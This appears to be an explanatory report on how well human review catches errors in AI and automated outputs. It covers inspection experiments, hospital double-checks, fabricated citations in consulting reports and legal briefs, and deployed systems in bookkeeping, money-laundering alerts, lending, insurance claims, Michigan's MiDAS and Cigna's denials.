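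In *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, Cymek (2024) studied pairs of people searching noisy images for a rare target. In the first experiment, the second inspector couldn't see what the first had marked. People working alone found 40% of the targets, and pairs found 71% between them. Two independent inspectors who each found 40% would together find about 64%. The pairs found more than that only because their members did a little better individually, finding 50% and 46%. At those rates, two independent inspectors would together find about 73%, so the pairs' misses were close to independent.

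In the second experiment, the second inspectors saw marks that supposedly came from a partner. They spent about a fifth less time on each image than the first inspectors and raised far fewer false alarms. But once the marks stopped and both inspectors could find the same targets, the pairs found 67% of them, which is not clearly different from the 70% found in the same part of the first experiment. The marks were scripted, so these pairs were partly artificial, and each experiment had only about 20 pairs.

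Cymek also describes an earlier experiment closer to office work, in which people checked a document that someone else had already reviewed. They spent less time and missed more errors if the first reviewer had been very reliable, but not if that reviewer had been less reliable. An accurate AI checker may therefore make people check less carefully.

### Double-checking in hospitals

For decades, hospitals have required two nurses to check certain medicines, so their experience shows what happens when a second check becomes routine. IVTeam's *Double checking and medication administration errors full text* summarizes a study by Westbrook and colleagues, who observed nurses giving more than 5,000 doses in a children's hospital. The nurses nearly always did the required double-check, but rarely did it independently. Usually one nurse shared information that could influence the other. These checks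 took 6.4 minutes each on average and were no better than a single check at reducing errors or their severity.

Patient Safety Learning's *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (2020) reports that when nurses double-checked a medicine without being required to, errors were rarer and less serious. This may be because nurses who ask for a second check have a reason to want one. But the study was observational, so more careful nurses may just ask more often.

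Other evidence also suggests the benefit is small. An older comparison, cited in *Oncology nurses’ beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications*, found 2.98 errors per 1,000 doses with one check and 2.12 with two. The second check therefore removed about 29% of the errors left after the first, whereas an independent check with an 80% detection rate would have removed 80% of them. According to PSNet's *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, a systematic review by Koyama and colleagues found only one high-quality study in which double-checking reduced errors.

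Part of the reason may be that people skip most of the check. In a hospital simulation, *Opioid Room of Horrors*, staff completed a median of one of the seven steps in the double-check. A second person's signature shows only that the person was there. A second review also failed at the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell.

### Are people and AI better together?

In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments that compared people working with AI to people alone and AI alone. Hedges' *g* measures the difference between two averages relative to the typical spread of individual results. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone ($g = 0.64$) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone ($g = -0.23$).

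Whether the person or the AI is better at the task matters most for review. According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), the two together did better than the person alone when the person was the better performer ($g = 0.46$), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better ($g = -0.54$). The invoice example shows how review can make results worse. If the reviewer changes every flagged invoice, and so introduces errors into the 490 that were already right, the firm ends up with 530 wrong invoices instead of the AI's original 200.

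These experiments date from 2020 to 2023 and mostly used older kinds of AI. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the overall loss disappeared when the analysis included only studies from 2022 and 2023. The loss reappeared in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), which combined 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI, almost all of them new. People working with AI again did better than people alone ($g = 0.53$), but in the 171 results that allowed the comparison, they again did worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone ($g = -0.35$).

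AI agents did the searching, reading and data extraction for this second analysis, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. The comparison is also severe, since it picks the better partner with hindsight, which a firm can't do without testing both. Most of the experiments measured joint performance on a task, so they don't show how many errors would escape two separate checks.

Combinations of a person and an AI did better when the two handled different parts of the task. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis for future experiments, because studies that divided the work may also have differed in other ways.

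### A simulation of food-assistance payments

A simulation from November 2026 looks at a division of labour of this kind. The Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP) helps low-income households in the United States buy food. From October 2027, states in which payment errors reach 6% of benefits will have to pay part of the cost, so they have a strong reason to check cases before paying. Chohlas-Wood (2026), in *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI*, compared three ways of choosing what staff should check:

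- Risk-only: a statistical model ranks cases by how likely they are to contain an error, and staff search the riskiest ones.
- AI-only: a language model reads every case file and flags specific discrepancies, and staff check only those flags.
- Combined: staff check the AI's flags first, then search the riskiest cases among those without flags.

So "AI-only" still involves people. The simulation uses real payment errors from government audits and a real risk model, but no AI read any case files. Chohlas-Wood assumed that the AI would flag 80% of the errors visible in a file, that 80% of its flags would be real errors, and that it could never detect income the household hadn't reported. Staff would take 5 minutes to check a flag and would correct 80% of the real errors flagged. An ordinary search of one part of a case, such as earnings, would take 10 minutes and succeed half the time.

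The results follow from those assumptions. Of the 27 jurisdictions (states and the District of Columbia) that started at or above 6%, the combined method brought 26 below it, risk-only 25 and AI-only 19. In the 25 that both the combined and risk-only methods brought below 6%, risk-only cost about seven times as much as the combined method at the median, counting only reviewers' time. AI flags alone quickly brought California below the threshold but couldn't do the same for Massachusetts, where too many errors were of a kind the AI was assumed not to detect.

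The sevenfold saving depends heavily on the assumption that checking a flag is quicker and more successful than searching. When Chohlas-Wood varied the assumed speeds and success rates, the combined method stayed cheaper in most jurisdictions. The AI-only result varied much more, from 14 to 27 jurisdictions, depending on which errors the AI could detect.

None of the simulation's variations included a higher chance that staff would miss the errors the AI had missed. The simulation gives a reviewer the same 50% chance of finding an undisclosed job as of finding a typing mistake, although the job leaves no trace in the file. If the errors that are hard for the AI to find are also hard for staff, the combined method will fix fewer of them than the simulation predicts. It is still reasonable to combine the two, because the AI and the staff look for errors in different ways, but a state would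 have to run a trial to measure how often both miss the same errors.

### Choosing and testing a pair

The evidence suggests that a second check adds more protection when it works by a different method from the first. A program that looks up every figure and an expert who judges the conclusion have different weaknesses, whereas two AI reviewers reading the same draft share many of theirs, even if they come from rival companies. If a firm uses two AI reviewers, giving one of them the original documents probably helps more than switching one to another company's model.

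Hiding the first verdict also makes sense when the second checker is software, but the benefit is less certain when the second checker is a person. Cymek cites a Dutch study of breast-cancer screening in which hiding the first reading led to slightly more cancers being detected and slightly more false alarms. A firm may want to hide first verdicts on large claims, where a missed error is expensive, and show them on small bills, such as those for stationery.

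Software can take over checking sums and lookups entirely, but telling a person to look for only one kind of error may backfire, as it did for the auditors in Bamber and Ramsay's experiment. It seems safer to assign the expert the conceptual errors and let them flag anything else they find.

Omissions need separate attention because people and AI reviewers both tend to miss them. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), an AI reviewer found 31% of the missing steps in arguments when given a generic instruction. It found 79% when the instruction listed the possible kinds of flaw, without increasing false alarms.

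A firm can estimate how much two checks overlap in what they miss by giving both the same seeded errors and counting how many get past both. If each check misses 20% of 50 seeded errors, about 2 should get past both if the misses are independent, and about 6 if their correlation is 0.5. A count of 4 would therefore do little to distinguish the two cases. With 200 seeded errors, the expected counts are 8 and 24, which are hard to confuse.

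## What happened when professional firms relied on human review?

The public evidence on how well professional firms review AI outputs comes mostly from documents in which an outsider found mistakes. The table lists five from 2025 and 2026. These cases can show how review fails but not how often, because the public doesn't hear about fake references that reviewers removed in time, and nobody has counted the reviewed reports and briefs that were sound. Planting errors in documents and counting how many the reviewers catch would show how well a firm's review works.

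| Document | Released | Errors came to light | Found by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte's welfare report for the Australian government | July 2025 | Late August 2025 | A university researcher |
| Deloitte's health workforce plan for Newfoundland and Labrador | May 2025 | November 22, 2025 | A local news outlet |
| EY Canada's report on loyalty points | Late 2025 | May 14, 2026 | GPTZero, a company that sells AI-detection software |
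| KPMG International's report on AI agents | October 2025 | June 2026 | GPTZero |
| Sullivan & Cromwell's bankruptcy motion | April 9, 2026 | April 16, 2026 | Opposing lawyers |

The errors in the motion lasted a week, while those in the four reports lasted from a month or two to about eight months. The most likely reason is that a lawyer gains by looking up every case the other side cites, whereas readers of a consulting report rarely have a reason to check the footnotes.

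### Deloitte's reports for two governments

Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations paid Deloitte about US$290,000 for a 237-page report. Paoli (2025), in *Deloitte was caught using AI in $290,000 report*, writes that the report cited academic papers that do not exist and included an invented quotation from a federal court judgment. The department said Deloitte had confirmed that "some" footnotes and references were incorrect, so the exact number is unclear.

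Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, noticed the problem when he read that a law professor at his university had written a book he had never heard of, on a subject outside her field. He spotted it at once because he knew the field, but anyone could have found it by searching a library catalogue for the title. Checking the quotation would have taken slightly longer, because it meant opening the judgment and searching for the words.

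Deloitte refunded the last instalment of its fee and supplied a corrected version, which disclosed that it had used a generative AI system. The firm told the Associated Press that it had resolved the matter with the client, but did not explain who had checked the references.

The Canadian report was longer and more expensive, at 526 pages and nearly 1.6 million dollars. The Independent's *Major N.L. healthcare report contains errors likely generated by A.I* identified at least four citations to papers that don't exist or appear not to. Two of the researchers Deloitte named as authors said the papers were not real. One of them, Gail Tomblin Murphy, had worked with only three of her six supposed co-authors. Another citation linked to a real article in a respiratory therapy journal, but on a different topic, so a program that tested only whether the link worked would have passed it.

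Deloitte Canada said it had used AI "selectively" to support a small number of citations and had not used it to write its Newfoundland and Labrador healthcare report. In The Independent's *Deloitte breaks silence on N.L. healthcare report*, the firm accepts full responsibility for the accuracy of its citations but doesn't describe any procedure for checking them.

In both countries, Deloitte said the corrections did not affect its findings. Looking up the citations can't test that claim. One of the missing Canadian papers was the stated evidence that paying staff to stay costs less, in the medium and long term, than recruiting and training new ones. Without that paper, the conclusion needs other support, and it takes someone who knows the research on health staffing to judge whether any exists. Martha MacLeod, the other researcher, told The Independent that her team had never done a cost-effectiveness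 analysis or had the financial data for one.

The province asked Deloitte, which had missed the errors, to review the whole report for more. The health department later said that the report's long-term value lay in its forecasting model and that the false citations did not affect the model. That may well be true, but four false citations are not evidence either way about the model.

The province's accounting regulator decided in May 2026 that it had no jurisdiction over a resident's complaint, according to the Canadian outlet Ricochet, because the province had hired Deloitte's consulting company and not its registered accounting firm. The professional duties that bind auditors therefore did not apply to the report, even though it carried Deloitte's name. The province did change its policy on disclosing AI use in the work it buys.

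### EY Canada's loyalty-points report

EY Canada's 44-page report was about fraud against loyalty programmes, such as those that award air miles. EY credited it to two partners and a senior manager, so experienced people had at least put their names to it.

Press accounts differ on how many of the EY report's citations were false. GPTZero's original investigation, *Chasing the Hallucinations*, says almost all the links in the table of sources were broken or fake and more than half of the titles matched no real source. According to Going Concern's *EY Gets Busted and Yeets Cybersecurity Report Littered With AI Hallucinations*, GPTZero's news release put the number at 16 out of 27, or 59%. Raconteur mentions another four that "may not exist online". Including those brings the total to 20 out of 27, or 74%, which is probably the basis for the figure of more than 70% in National Technology News'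 *EY withdraws AI-generated cybersecurity report after fabricated citations found*. The release also gave a figure of 72%, but that was GPTZero's estimate of how much of the report AI had generated.

GPTZero has a commercial interest in these findings. It searches for consulting reports automatically, runs its own citation checker on them and ends its write-up by inviting readers to try the product. Some of its verdicts are also open to question. For four of the eight allegedly false sources it details, the only reason it gives is a dead link, and it concedes that one of those articles may have been taken down. In its later work on KPMG, it did not count a dead link as a sign of fabrication. Still, a GPTZero employee checked the software's results by hand, and EY withdrew the report.

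Some of the errors can be found without GPTZero's software. EY's executive summary valued all the world's loyalty points at 200 billion dollars and said that 30% to 50% of points go unused. Page 10 gave 200 billion dollars as the value of the unused points alone. If at most half of all points are unused, the total would have to be at least $200/0.5 = 400$ billion dollars. A reader who compared the two passages could have caught this without looking anything up. Abdul Ghani, an accounting manager writing in a magazine for accountants, also says that an ordinary check of whether the figures were consistent would have found the error.

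Each version of the 200 billion figure cited a different nonexistent source, one a Forbes article and the other a McKinsey report. The McKinsey title had appeared word for word six months earlier in the source list of a post on a little-known financial technology site. Software that searched the web for the title would have found that post and might have counted it as a match. A check would catch the error only if it required finding the McKinsey report itself.

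Elsewhere, the source was real but the claim was wrong. EY wrote on page 6 that fraud attacks on loyalty programmes had risen 89% since 2019, and on page 11 that they had risen 89% between 2018 and 2019. GPTZero found a real source that partly supported the second version. A check that the source exists would pass that citation, and someone would have to read the source to notice that page 6 presented one year's increase as an increase over several years.

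According to ACS, Australia's professional body for technology workers, EY told reporters that it takes accuracy seriously, has an "organisation-wide commitment to the responsible use of AI" and was reviewing how it had come to publish the report. This leaves open whether EY had required anyone to open the report's sources. By the time EY withdrew the report, an Australian article that referred to it had run in more than 60 newspapers.

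### KPMG's report on AI agents

KPMG's report used examples from many countries to show how companies use AI agents to serve customers. KPMG was more specific than EY about its rules. In City AM's *KPMG report on AI found riddled with AI hallucinations*, a spokesperson says the firm expects staff to follow guidelines that include "human oversight to validate content and verify independent sources". Anyone who had properly checked the content and sources would have found most of the errors.

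The second instalment of GPTZero's *Chasing the Hallucinations* examined all 45 of the report's citations. Five accurately identified a real source. Another 28 could be matched to one but had a wrong title, author or date, and the last 12 were too vague to trace. GPTZero also judged whether each of the 33 traceable sources supported KPMG's claim. It published the two sets of verdicts separately, but combining them gives this:

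| Citation | Source supports the claim | Supports it partly | Does not support it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate (5) | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Altered (28) | 11 | 5 | 12 |

An accurate citation therefore didn't mean that the claim was sound. A strict lookup would have passed the five accurate citations, only one of which fully supported what KPMG had written. It would also have flagged 11 altered citations whose sources did support the claims. The numbers are small and the judgments are GPTZero's, but they suggest that a lookup would have been more useful for showing that the report had a serious problem than for testing each claim. If software flags 40 of 45 citations, a firm can tell that the work needs to be redone without knowing which claims are false.

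Catching most of the unsupported claims required reading the sources more than it required expertise. KPMG cited a 2019 press release from a Japanese railway as evidence that the railway used AI agents, but the release doesn't mention AI. KPMG also credited an Austrian electricity company with technology that belonged to a Swedish start-up in which the company had invested. The "agents" in a source about the Dutch telecoms company KPN were people. Assuming ten minutes per source, reading all 45 would have taken seven and a half hours.

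The AI news site The Decoder reports that the Financial Times verified GPTZero's findings and that all the organisations named disputed the case studies. KPMG removed the report and said it was reviewing how the report came to be published.

It isn't clear whether anyone at KPMG reviewed the report before publication. GPTZero suspects that nobody checked the citations, claims or sources. Ghani, writing about all four consulting reports, finds it almost impossible to believe that the firms published them without any review, and thinks it more likely that reviewers looked for the mistakes people make, such as misjudgments and wrong calculations, and trusted the rest. Neither offers evidence from inside the firms. The remedy depends on which explanation is right, because a firm whose staff skip reviews has to enforce its rules, while a firm whose reviewers read the report and noticed nothing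 wrong has to change how they review.

GPTZero says its product catches 99 out of 100 flawed citations but has a higher rate of false alarms, because it flags anything it can't verify online. The company doesn't give that rate, so a firm can't tell how many flags on a mostly sound report would be wrong.

### Sullivan & Cromwell's motion

Sullivan & Cromwell, a leading Wall Street law firm, had the most explicit rules of the four firms. Andrew Dietderich, the partner responsible, described them in an apology to the judge (Sullivan & Cromwell, *In re Prince Global Holdings Limited*, 2026). Before using AI tools, lawyers had to complete two training modules with the instruction to "trust nothing and verify everything". Under the office manual, they had to check every answer and citation from an AI program independently. The firm had a separate process for reviewing legal citations, whether or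 not AI had produced them.

Dietderich wrote that the lawyers had not followed the firm's AI policy, the first of its two checks, when they prepared the motion. The second check, a citation review, missed the AI's errors and others that people seemed to have made.

Nobody did the checking that the policy called for, so the policy's failure is little evidence of how many errors a careful lawyer would find. The failure of the citation review is only slightly more informative, because Dietderich did not explain how thorough the review was. A reviewer who opened every case and still missed the errors would be more worrying than one who only checked the format of the citations.

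The firm listed corrections to 21 paragraphs or notes of the motion, covering volume and page numbers, dates, quotations and descriptions of court rulings. Some of the quotations were apparently invented and attributed to real cases, according to ABA Journal's *Elite Wall Street law firm apologizes for error-laden motion created by AI*. A lookup would catch a wrong volume number, and software that compared each quotation with the text of the decision would catch an invented one. A lawyer would still need to judge whether a court's reasoning supports the argument.

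After learning of the errors, the firm re-read its other filings in the case and listed 21 further corrections. It believes AI caused none of these mistakes, most of which are small, such as references to the wrong paragraph of another document. The review process was evidently missing errors even where AI was not involved, as one would expect from the earlier experiments on proofreading and auditing.

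Boies Schiller Flexner, a firm on the other side of the case, found the errors. Sullivan & Cromwell apologised, thanked the opposing firm, filed a corrected motion nine days after the original and said it was considering changes to its training and review.

### Other cases that came to light in 2026

In another legal case, reviewers did check the citations. In a Delaware dispute over legal fees, opposing lawyers found fabricated quotations and invented legal propositions in a brief from Richards, Layton & Finger, although the cases it cited were real. Richard Rollo, who signed the brief and chaired the firm's AI subcommittee, had used an AI search tool to help draft and condense the arguments. According to Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, Rollo gave the citation check to a junior lawyer and a paralegal, then filed the brief without verifying the authorities himself. The firm's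 policy required an experienced lawyer to review AI output, and more than 200 employees had completed its training on AI ethics.

This brief would have passed a lookup that checks only whether cases exist. Comparing its quotations with the decisions would have caught the invented quotations. When the opponents objected, Rollo filed a correction that removed the quotation marks but kept the inaccurate descriptions of the cases. The corrected brief would have passed the quotation check even though it still misstated the law.

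The judge later ordered Rollo to pay $2,500 personally and spared the firm because of its policy and training. This gives firms a reason to have both, but the protection doesn't depend on whether the reviews find errors, so a firm that wanted only to avoid sanctions could stop at policies and training.

GPTZero has continued to investigate consulting firms. In July it reported fabricated citations and claims in four reports from PwC Middle East, and PwC said it was updating "a limited number of supporting citations", according to The Decoder. In November, GPTZero flagged 31 citations in three papers linked to Accenture. Tech Times UK's *Accenture's AI Report Contained 31 Fake Citations* (2026) reports that the firm blamed human error for the mistakes in one of them, a report on agriculture, and said the other two were not official Accenture publications. Accenture said it had found no evidence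 that AI was to blame. Even if that is right, the review still failed, because it is supposed to catch false references whether a person or an AI wrote them.

### Who files fabricated citations in court?

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the French business school HEC Paris, keeps a database of court decisions that deal with AI fabrications. It had 1,333 entries in April 2026, up from around 90 a year earlier (Mukunda, 2026, *Sullivan & Cromwell Legal Snafu Shreds AI's Hype*), and 2,334 by November 23 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*).

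Most of these entries are not failures of expert review, because the people who filed the documents had no lawyer. In October, Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, analysed the 1,492 American entries and found that 885 involved people representing themselves and 587 involved lawyers. Entries involving American lawyers still rose quickly, from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026. Worldwide, more than 800 entries involve licensed lawyers, according to *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026).

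Charlotin's database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, doesn't give an error rate for lawyers. It covers decisions in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on fabricated material, plus a few in which AI use was only alleged. It leaves out fake citations that went unnoticed, and no one knows how many filings lawyers prepared with AI, checked and got right.

New cases now seem to be falling. Charlotin logged 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth up to late November. He attributes the fall mostly to better AI models and tools. He also told Robert that he doesn't think there are that many cases, all things considered. Some of the fall may be due to delay, if recent decisions take time to reach the database.

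Sobel, Liu and Park (2026), in *A Typology of Typos*, searched millions of legal filings from 2015 to 2025 and detected no spike in invalid case citations. One reason they offer is that people are bad at citation too, which presumably makes AI's mistakes hard to distinguish from human ones. In biomedical research, a Lancet study cited by Raconteur found fabricated references in about 57 of every 10,000 papers by early 2026, 12 times as many as in 2023. There seems to be no comparable figure for consulting reports.

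The kinds of error in the known failures are probably also unrepresentative. Hicks describes tests of AI-written briefs in which even the strongest models sometimes conceded points unnecessarily, dropped good arguments or relied on decisions that had been set aside. A lawyer who finds an invented case in an opponent's brief will tell the judge, but has every reason to keep quiet about a needless concession. Likewise, a consulting firm's client can prove that a cited paper doesn't exist much more easily than that a recommendation is poor. A lookup or someone reading the source could have caught most of the errors in these cases, but those are also the errors that outsiders can most easily find.

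## What do deployed systems in finance, accounting and claims handling show?

The faulty reports and briefs from professional firms came to light because outsiders read them. Few people outside a firm see its coded transactions or closed alerts, but the firm handles enough of them to measure how long the work takes and how often staff step in. Financial firms use AI mostly for this kind of internal work. Cambridge Judge Business School's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) found that four of the industry's five most common uses were back-office functions, and that 79% of respondents were at least piloting AI for process automation.

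### Confidence scores in bookkeeping

The best field study is by Jung Ho Choi of Stanford and Chloe Xie of MIT, who surveyed 277 accountants and analysed detailed records from 79 small and mid-sized firms that use AI accounting tools (Murray, 2025, *AI Is Reshaping Accounting Jobs by Doing the "Boring" Stuff*). The software classifies transactions, reconciles accounts and records accruals, which are costs a firm has incurred but not yet paid (Choi and Xie, *Generative AI in Financial Reporting*).

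The software gives each classification a confidence score, an estimate of how likely it is to be right (PYMNTS's *Does Gen AI in Accounting Live up to the Hype?*). If the scores are well calibrated, about 95% of the classifications scored at 0.95 are right. A firm can only check the calibration by comparing a sample of classifications with known answers.

Experienced accountants stepped in more often when the AI's confidence score was low. Less experienced ones sometimes accepted the AI's answer despite a low score and sometimes underused good suggestions, according to Choi and Xie's paper as quoted by CFO Dive. Accountants can use low scores to find entries to check, but they still have to know the right account. MIT Sloan's *How generative AI can make accountants more productive* reports that when the AI suggested a diverging category for an uncertain transaction, accountants still tended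 to follow it.

The more experienced accountants also used AI for different tasks. An economics blog post, *Some good news for human accountants in the face of generative AI* (2025), quotes the paper's estimate that accountants with one standard deviation more experience used AI 6% more for categorising transactions and 3% less for accruals, which take more judgment. So part of the experienced accountants' advantage may come from giving the AI easier tasks.

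Accountants who used AI reportedly supported 55% more clients a week and spent 8.5 percentage points less of their time on data entry, or about three and a half hours of a 40-hour week. They also closed the monthly books 7.5 days sooner. For the average accountant, who took 21.6 days to close a month, that would be a cut of about 35%.

Ledger detail, measured by the number of different accounts in use, rose by 12%. Splitting "payroll" into wages, bonuses and benefits makes a ledger more informative, provided that each payment goes into the right account. The measure doesn't show whether that happened, because software that assigned the same payments to the three accounts at random would score just as well.

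### What Choi and Xie randomised

Choi and Xie (2024) first registered the project as a randomised controlled trial. The revised registration, *Human + AI in Accounting* (2025), uses field data for most of its questions and keeps randomisation for a separate experiment. The 7.5 days and the 12% come from the field data, in which firms chose whether to use AI. A well-run firm might adopt new software early and also close its books quickly for other reasons. The software company introduced its product at different firms at different times, which allows better comparisons, but a firm may have reorganised its accounts department in the same month it started using the product.

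Choi and Xie planned an experiment that would randomly assign 50 accountants to work with AI and 50 to work without it. In the pilot, participants with AI categorised transactions faster and more accurately than those without. This is good evidence that the software helps, and it is the closest the study comes to measuring errors.

Average accuracy could have risen even if the accountants caught none of the AI's mistakes. Suppose an accountant working alone gets 85 out of 100 transactions right and the AI gets 90. An accountant who accepts everything the AI proposes will also get 90 right, without catching any of its mistakes. Murray says the study offers early evidence that AI errors may pass through accounting systems with a human in the loop, but we can't tell from the gain in average accuracy how many do.

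We also don't know how many errors ended up in the 79 firms' ledgers. The registration gives accrual quality and timeliness as examples of reporting quality but doesn't list an error rate among the outcomes. To measure one, the researchers would have needed independent accountants to recode a sample of finished transactions. Among the accountants surveyed, 62% were concerned about AI errors.

### Sending only the uncertain items to a person

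Many firms now use confidence scores to decide which items a person sees. CPA.com's *2025 AI in Accounting Report* says accounting systems increasingly flag transactions below a confidence threshold, so that accountants become "reviewers, not doers". How well this works depends on what share of the errors get low scores.

*Categorising SME Bank Transactions with Machine Learning and Synthetic Data Generation* (2025) reports on a model that its developers tested on small businesses' bank transactions. The model categorised 73.5% of all the transactions correctly and 88.6% of the half it was most confident about, so it must have been right on about 58.4% of the other half.

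In 100 transactions, that is about 21 errors in the half with lower confidence scores and 6 in the other half. If a person reviews only the lower-scoring half, even a perfect reviewer misses 6 of the 27 errors. A reviewer who finds 80% of the errors in that half catches about 17, and about 10 remain. The scores are useful, since nearly four-fifths of the errors are in the lower-scoring half. But a firm that measured its reviewers only on the items they reviewed would report a detection rate of 80%, when the rate for the whole process was 63%.

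Raising the threshold doesn't remove the problem, because the model was still wrong almost 10% of the time when its confidence was at least 0.8. A firm can estimate how many errors get through by having someone check a random sample of the confident items too. Storing the confidence scores also lets auditors see what a different threshold would have flagged. The system for auditing customer statements described in *Automated Population-Level Audit Assurance via AI-Based Document Intelligence* (2026) stores a score for every value it extracts.

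That transaction model is small and fairly old. Current AI agents can attempt much more of the month-end close, but they are not yet consistent. *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 160 tasks, such as reconciling accounts and calculating accruals, set in invented companies. A task required about seven files on average, and accountants wrote the correct answers and marking criteria. In July, the best model, Claude Fable 5, met 56.4% of the criteria.

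Each model tried every task eight times. The best model got 21.5% of tasks completely right at least once, but no model got more than 2.6% completely right all eight times. The designers had planted contradictions in the files, so ordinary bookkeeping is probably easier, and stronger models have come out since. Still, because the models were so inconsistent, a manager who watches an agent reconcile an account correctly in March learns less about how it will do in April than they would from watching a bookkeeper do the same work.

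### Money-laundering alerts

For decades, banks have used software to look for money laundering. The software scans every transaction and raises alerts, and investigators then close each alert or file a suspicious activity report with the government. So a person sees every alert but almost none of the transactions that didn't trigger one.

The Bank Policy Institute, which represents large American banks, surveyed 19 institutions for its 2018 report *Getting to Effectiveness*. In 2017 these institutions reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed about 640,000 suspicious activity reports, or one for every 25 alerts. Some reports cover several alerts, but most alerts evidently led to no report. The reports themselves are only suspicions, and at the median bank 4% of them led to a follow-up from law enforcement.

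Newer AI systems aim to cut the false alarms. In 2023 Google said HSBC, using Google's software, was finding two to four times as much confirmed suspicious activity with over 60% fewer alerts. If both figures are right, investigators' time is much better spent. But Google sells the product, and "confirmed" means the bank's investigators agreed with an alert. Neither figure measures how much laundering the system missed.

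A bank can estimate this by examining transactions that fall just short of triggering an alert. U.S. Bank did so with its older, rule-based system. Federal prosecutors in Manhattan, who announced a settlement with the bank in February 2018, said its staff found in 2011 that about a quarter of the activity sampled this way should have led to a suspicious activity report. The alert thresholds were too high, but the bank stopped the testing instead of lowering them. It had limited the number of alerts based on how many investigators it employed.

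After the testing stopped, the bank's figures would have looked better. Investigators had a manageable queue, but they could not tell from it which cases they never received. Supervisors now expect banks to test below their thresholds, though few banks publish the results.

### Lending

Upstart is an American company whose AI assesses loan applicants for banks and credit unions. In its annual report for 2024, it says that about nine in ten of its loans were fully automated, meaning no one at Upstart had to be involved between the customer's first request and the loan. For the rest, staff may have to check documents or speak to the applicant.

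The automation rate covers only loans that Upstart's partners made. Suppose 1,000 people apply, the software turns down 700, and 270 of the 300 loans go through without staff involvement. The automation rate would be 90% regardless of who, if anyone, reviewed the 700 refusals.

If the AI approves someone who can't repay, the lender finds out within a few years, but nobody finds out if it turns down someone who would have repaid, because there is no loan to track. A falling default rate could therefore mean that the AI has become more accurate or simply that it refuses more people.

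Mortgage lenders have a better system for sampling. Fannie Mae, the government-backed company that buys mortgages from lenders, provides software that either recommends approval or refers the application to a person. Its guide also requires lenders to recheck a random sample of the mortgages they have made, normally 10%. Reviewers verify the borrower's income, employment and other facts again. Because the sample is random, it includes loans that looked good, and its defect rate applies to all the loans made, though not to the applications refused.

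### Insurance claims

Lemonade, an American insurer, said in its 2020 prospectus that its claims software handled about a third of claims from start to finish, paying or declining them without human intervention. The rest went to staff. In 2021, after public criticism of how it used AI, the company said it never let AI reject claims. The two statements are hard to reconcile. Whether the software could decline claims matters for review because customers complain about wrongful denials but rarely about wrongful payments.

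Medicare, the US government's health insurance for older people, publishes much more about errors. It pays more than a billion traditional Medicare claims a year, nearly all after only automated checks, and reviewers look at the medical records for fewer than 1%. Each year, the agency that runs Medicare also requests the records for a random sample of tens of thousands of claims, and medical reviewers decide whether each payment was proper. For 2024, the agency estimated that 7.66% of the money paid, about $31.7 billion, was improper.

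Many of those payments lacked the right paperwork but may have been for care that patients needed, so the figure overstates how much money Medicare wrongly lost. The reviewers presumably also miss some problems. But by going back to the original records, they can estimate the errors that escape a system that processes almost everything without them. The same method would work equally well for an insurer that used AI.

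### Michigan's fraud findings

From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency used a computer system called MiDAS to accuse people of fraud without human involvement. Over roughly that period, the system flagged 53,633 cases (Michigan Public's *State review* (2016)). The agency later reviewed 22,427 of the findings the system had made by itself and found 93% were wrong, according to a Guardian report in the AI Incident Database.

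Staff had played some part in about 28,000 other findings by the agency. Shortly before the agency finished reviewing them, Government Technology reported that their error rate was lower but "still significant". The rate usually given for them is 44%.

These figures are shares of the accusations that went out, so we can't use them to work out how many wrong accusations staff stopped, or to conclude that human involvement halved the error rate. The number staff stopped depends on how many of the accusations they received were wrong, as two invented cases show. Each case starts with 1,000 accusations and assumes that staff let every correct one through.

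| Share wrong before staff saw them | Wrong accusations received | Wrong accusations let through | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 93% | 930 | 55 | 94% |
| 50% | 500 | 393 | 21% |

In both cases, 44% of the accusations that go out are wrong. Staff were excellent reviewers of a nearly hopeless system if the accusations they received were as bad as the fully automated ones, but they stopped very little if they received a better mix. Nobody assigned the cases at random, so we can't tell from the two rates which is closer to the truth. An error rate this high even with a person involved suggests that the agency needed to fix or switch off the system before deciding how to review its results.

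The harm lasted much longer than the automation. The state fined innocent people tens of thousands of dollars, and in autumn 2015 the agency said employees would start double-checking the system's findings (FOX 17 (2016)). The 93% figure appeared more than a year later. People affected by MiDAS waited nearly nine years for a settlement (University of Michigan (2024)). The state has since chosen Deloitte to replace the system under a $78 million contract, Bridge Michigan reports.

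### Cigna's claim denials

In Michigan, the process often ran without a person, but at Cigna, a large American health insurer, a doctor signed every denial. ProPublica's *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (Rucker, Miller and Armstrong, 2023) describes a system called PXDX, which checked whether Cigna accepted the test or treatment for the patient's diagnosis. If not, the system passed the claim to a company doctor for denial.

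Internal documents showed that over two months in 2022, doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. A former Cigna doctor told ProPublica that they could submit 50 denials in ten seconds without opening the patients' files. Nobody can read a medical record in 1.2 seconds, so the average is best understood as the time it took to approve claims in batches.

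Cigna disputed the account, saying that PXDX was a simple code-matching tool that involved no AI, that it sped up payment for common, low-cost tests, and that the review took place after patients had received the care. Even if all of this is true, the doctors' review adds almost nothing if they don't open the file, because the result then depends entirely on whether the matching rule is right for that patient.

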